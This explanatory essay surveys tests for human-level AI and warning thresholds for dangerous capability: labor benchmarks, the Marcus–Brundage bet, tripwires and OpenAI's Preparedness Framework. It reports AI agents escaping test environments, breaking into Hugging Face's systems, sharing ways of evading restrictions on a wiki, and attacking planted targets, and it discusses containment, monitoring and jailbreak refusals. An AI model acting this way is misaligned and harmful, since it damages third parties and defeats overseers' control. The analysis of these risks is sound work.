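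The Remote Labor Index comes closer to Nilsson's idea than an ordinary exam. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected real projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, including animation, architecture and game design. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

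That is a remarkable rise in thirteen months, but holding a job involves more than finishing projects. Before the agent starts, somebody has found the client, agreed on the work and written the brief. The index also leaves out work that depends on talking with the client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management. An employee has to handle all of that, remember what went wrong last month and notice when an assignment makes no sense.

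A single percentage also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. An AI that could do every project in two fields out of five, and none in the others, would score 40% on the index. It could replace some freelancers entirely, and Nilsson might count their jobs. An AI that succeeded on two projects out of five in every field would also score 40%. But if no one could tell in advance which two would succeed, it might hold no job at all, because few clients would keep a freelancer whose work was unacceptable more than half the time.

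### Marcus's challenges

Marcus has been proposing replacements for the Turing test since 2014. That June, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded a third of the judges at a London event that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its ignorance and poor English. Marcus responded in the *New Yorker* by proposing to test whether a program could watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it. The questions could be about why someone acted as they did, and a charming persona would not help a program much in answering them.

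Marcus proposed a longer list in 2022, after Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, describe five challenges that Marcus compiled with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who wrote most of the Winograd schemas. AI would have to do three of the five: understand films, understand novels, cook in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus offered $100,000, and other people raised the pool to $500,000. Musk had not replied when the article appeared.

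Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Gary Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. In an ordinary bet at those odds, taking Brundage's side would make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. The 54 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

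Marcus and Brundage left out cooking and other physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They allowed some tailoring to individual tasks, but not ten completely separate systems. They suggested a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. A panel acceptable to both will decide the outcome, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if it needs them. It can credit AI with a task nobody has tried if the judges think existing systems could do it.

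By the end of 2026, the ten tasks fall into three groups:

| Task | Evidence so far | What the judges must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a new novel's plot, characters and motives | Strong | How many errors "reliably" allows |
| Turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Strong | Whether AI succeeds on 20 papers out of 20 |
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers | In dispute | What counts as following it |
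| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality | In dispute | Which errors are "obvious" hallucinations |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | In dispute | How many briefs to check |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | In dispute | How hard to look for bugs |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | In dispute | What is "paradigm-shifting", and how much human help is too much |
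| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Not shown | Which games to try |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction | Not shown | Whether the books are good enough |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Not shown | Whether the scripts are good enough |

Looking back on 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". An outside review, *2025 in AI predictions*, agreed that AI could not do four of them, though it said AI could perhaps pass the reading task. It also quotes Brundage's 2025 forecast that AI would be "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027.

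The case for the mathematics task has become strong because AI can now produce long formal proofs. In September 2025, Math Inc.'s Gauss system completed a computer-checked proof of the strong prime number theorem in three weeks, with guidance from mathematicians. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage had already narrowed the task to proofs that rely only on results that are in existing formal libraries or can be traced back to them with limited extra reading. The standard of 20 out of 20 is still severe, since a program that translates 98% of such papers correctly would pass only about two times in three.

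For most of the disputed tasks, the dispute is about reliability. AI agents can write programs far longer than 10,000 lines, but almost no software of that length is free of bugs, whoever writes it. Lawyers have embarrassed themselves with AI-written briefs that cite invented cases, but a few bad briefs do not show that the best system would fail under careful testing. The weakness in visual perception that Kelly and colleagues measured counts against AI on the film task. The novel and code tasks use the word "reliably" without defining it numerically, so two honest judges could disagree about the same test results.

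Tests based on scientific discovery also require judges to separate the AI's contribution from people's. Two of the makers of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but people had chosen the problem and designed the system. AI has since helped to prove famous theorems. Judges who count these proofs as scientific discoveries must still decide whether work guided by mathematicians had "little or no human involvement."

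"Pulitzer-caliber" is even vaguer. In 2012 the Pulitzer jury for fiction nominated three books, but the board gave the prize to none of them. If the people who award the prize can disagree about whether any book deserves it, a panel assembled for a bet is unlikely to find an exact standard.

Brundage cannot avoid this kind of judgment, because three of the ten tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Even if AI did the other seven perfectly, he would need the judges to accept at least one of these. One reader of the bet objected that few people could do any of the three tasks, and that the three demand something closer to superintelligence than AGI. Marcus could therefore win in 2027 even if AI by then matched most people at all mental work.

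## Which milestones give warning of dangerous capability

Most tests for human-level AI are poor warnings of danger, because a system can become dangerous without passing them, or pass some of them and remain fairly harmless. GPT-4.5, which passed the Turing test, came out in February 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the company's first release of a model with "High" cybersecurity capability to a year later. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). That ability would be valuable to a criminal even if Astra could not make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. There is little agreement about which markers would give better warning.

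### Milestones that make others possible

Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition. Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a three-step procedure that begins after someone names the event people want to be warned about.

1. Researchers ask experts what is holding AI back. The questions should stay close to what each expert knows: a machine-learning researcher can describe where her methods fail, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation, restated as something AI would have to achieve, becomes a milestone.
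2. The experts draw a map of the milestones. An arrow from one to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second. They argue about the arrows and vote if they cannot agree.
3. They pick as canaries the milestones with many outgoing arrows, or those that block the only route to something important.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on AI that performs like an average adult at economically relevant tasks. They mapped milestones drawn from interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science and neuroscience. One chain on the map runs from handling abstract concepts, through recognising things that cannot be seen (numbers, or other people's intentions), to reasoning about causes. From the map they identified three candidate canaries: recognising unseen things, flexible memory, and variable binding, which roughly means keeping track of which thing fills which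 role. They supposed that variable binding underpins grammar, mathematical reasoning and several other abilities.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that their map was "far from definitive", because they had drawn the arrows themselves, without the group of experts that the method calls for. They also recognized that a poorly understood milestone may turn out to be several. A canary might unlock the later milestones so quickly that nobody has time to prepare, and a good map of the route to human-level AI could help developers get there sooner. They still preferred watching a few false canaries to missing a real one.

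It has also become clear since 2021 that nobody can easily tell whether AI has reached the milestones Etzioni called canaries. Language models now write grammatically and help to prove theorems, and the map placed both abilities downstream of variable binding. The models may have acquired variable binding, or they may have found a way around it. If observers can infer that AI has reached a milestone only from the abilities it was supposed to precede, the milestone has given them no warning.

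The method looks more promising for a narrow danger, such as the manipulation of elections, its other illustration. The experts to ask are people who run online political campaigns. If they report that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot, researchers can map what would make bots more convincing, and regulators can watch for it. Voters' ability to recognise bots is easy to observe, and the Turing test results suggest that this obstacle has largely gone.

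### Thresholds for particular abilities

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also started from specific harms. In two 2024 papers for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, "If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction" and "A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI", he proposed that developers commit in advance to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying the model if the safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky called such an ability a tripwire. One of his examples is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

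People who disagree about when an ability will arrive can accept the same tripwire commitment. Someone who thinks the ability is decades away expects the commitment to require little for now, and someone who expects it next year gets the safeguards. Etzioni also wanted to avoid arguments about dates, but he would have let most of the preparation start once a canary milestone was reached. A tripwire is instead the deadline for finishing preparation, and a company that isn't ready by then has to stop. This deals with the problem of short lead time if the company does stop.

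OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds of this kind. OpenAI tracks an ability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability must also be measurable, and the harm must be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these criteria, and each has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

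| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process for a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
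| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |

### The August 2026 cybersecurity case

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The framework's guideline for a Critical model was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

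OpenAI did something milder. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements. Other work continued, with isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. Even so, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, thought this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. A White House official said that OpenAI had volunteered its plans to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

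Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. But OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to an accident in July, when its agents broke into another company's systems, so the threshold was not the only cause.

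By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI assembled 20 more recent flaws, and during that test Astra discovered and used two previously unknown ones. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. These tests are much closer to the harm in question than any of Etzioni's canaries.

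OpenAI also decided that its safeguards were now sufficient. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August, and it released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on further layers of protection to catch the attempts Astra did not refuse.

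The commitment had some effect, since OpenAI found the ability before release and accepted burdens including monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it watches. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, interpreted the results and judged its own safeguards. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized the company for not working out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. A company that promises to halt until it has specified adequate safeguards can resume as soon as it specifies some that it considers adequate. The promise would be firmer if outside evaluators made the final decision, using a standard written in advance.

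### Why automated AI research is on the list

Karnofsky's tripwires and OpenAI's thresholds both include AI that automates AI research, although research harms nobody directly. OpenAI tracks this capability because new abilities could then appear faster than the company's checks can detect their dangers, including loss of control of the system.

Faster research would also shorten the warning time that every other marker provides. OpenAI released its first model with High cybersecurity capability in February 2026 and its first with Critical capability in September. If progress had been five times as fast, the gap between them would have been about six weeks instead of seven months.

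This threshold is hard to measure early enough to give warning. OpenAI's leading indicator is a research agent better than human scientists, and its lagging indicator is a sustained speed-up in the development of new models. If the company waits three months to be sure of a fivefold speed-up, it will by then have made as much progress as in fifteen months at the 2024 pace. The High level is supposed to come earlier, but it compares AI's help with that of an imaginary engineer, and the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided does not convert directly into that comparison.

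### Whether any event will settle the matter

Thresholds are useful only if people act when AI crosses them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that any event would persuade them to act. His 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" begins with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

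Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm both provides evidence of a fire and lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that there would be no such alarm for AI, and that shortly before human-level AI arrived, respectable people would still be able to say it was decades away.

He doubted that experts could tell which advances were near. At a conference he asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, one of them named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. The prediction barely held, because the program from Etzioni's institute passed that mark in late 2019.

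Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in "Beyond Fire Alarms" (2021). She doubted that real fire alarms work mainly by sparing people embarrassment, since people often ignore them. She also doubted that embarrassment explains most of the inaction on AI. She argued that people don't have to choose between one decisive alarm and nothing, because evidence can accumulate, and people can talk openly about a risk and start work on it while others remain unconvinced.

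An incident in July 2026 might have served as an alarm. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, in a supposedly isolated environment with some safeguards reduced. The models got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get information that would help with the test. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real case of AI escaping human control, though the immediate damage was limited.

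Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the break-in "a warning shot to not make them smarter" (quoted in Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). Others were unconvinced. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, Wilkins reported holes in the company's story (*Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, 2026). In September, President Trump rejected calls for more oversight after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slowdown (PBS News, *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls*, 2026). Yudkowsky's prediction has held up well so far.

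In October, Etzioni debated the break-in with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who has long warned about AI. They disagreed about whether it was a case of rogue AI or human error, according to *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026).

Evidence supports both readings. People had lowered the safeguards, and after further tests OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. But the company also built a simulated version of the test, with tempting targets in the surrounding systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of trials without its usual safeguards. Human error can explain how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain well why they attacked anyone. Astra never went after the targets, which is encouraging, although a model that recognised the trap would also have avoided them.

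Etzioni and Tegmark nonetheless agreed that corporate self-regulation will not work and that AI systems should get only the access they need. This is good evidence for Grace's view, because both remedies make sense whichever man is right about the cause. OpenAI also acted without waiting for a consensus, and immediately after the incident it paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let each kind of work resume only after checking it.

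The incident also shows that models below a threshold can still be dangerous. Astra played no part in the break-in, and OpenAI had rated its previous models High, so the agents were apparently below the Critical level. The framework's entry for High cybersecurity capability already warned that a model able to get around OpenAI's containment could undermine the company's efforts to track every other risk.

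Some warnings reach the public too late. Raphael Kahan (2026) reports in *ה-AI יצא משליטה, OpenAI ידעה* that before the Hugging Face break-in, thousands of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and turned a German wiki into a message board. For weeks they used it to share ways of evading restrictions, and they tried to cope with an administrator who kept deleting their posts. OpenAI knew, but the public found out only months later. Even a striking event cannot serve as a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense if one company keeps it to itself.

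### Watching deployment instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think capability is the wrong thing to watch. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species. A follow-up essay, "AGI Is Not a Milestone" (2025), argues that no level of capability will bring sudden effects.

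Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that a new ability has little effect until companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations rearrange their work, and each of these stages is slow. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work, which took decades. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill, because users and regulators demand reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion was unmistakable and had immediate consequences, whereas the effects of AGI would depend on what people allowed it to do.

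Medicine fits this account. In Google's experiment with actors playing patients, an AI system outperformed doctors at diagnosis, yet Utah's pilot lets a different system do little more than renew prescriptions. The decisions of regulators and insurers, as well as test scores, can help indicate when AI will change hospitals.

The Hugging Face break-in fits it badly. No customer had adopted the agents, which were still in a developer's test, so deployment statistics would have given Hugging Face no warning. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff before it can benefit from a model, but an attack needs only a capable system and a vulnerable target. Constantin counted at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments within three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered.

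Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was modest and the remedies ordinary. Much of OpenAI's response was to isolate networks, remove unnecessary privileges and watch the logs, as organisations already do against human intruders. That reply is reasonable for break-ins on this scale, but it works less well for biology, where the framework's Critical level concerns a new pathogen that could kill millions of people, with few defences available. One release would be enough, so the slow adoption of AI by hospitals and businesses would not protect anyone. Warning of such a danger has to come from testing what a model can do before anyone outside the laboratory uses it.
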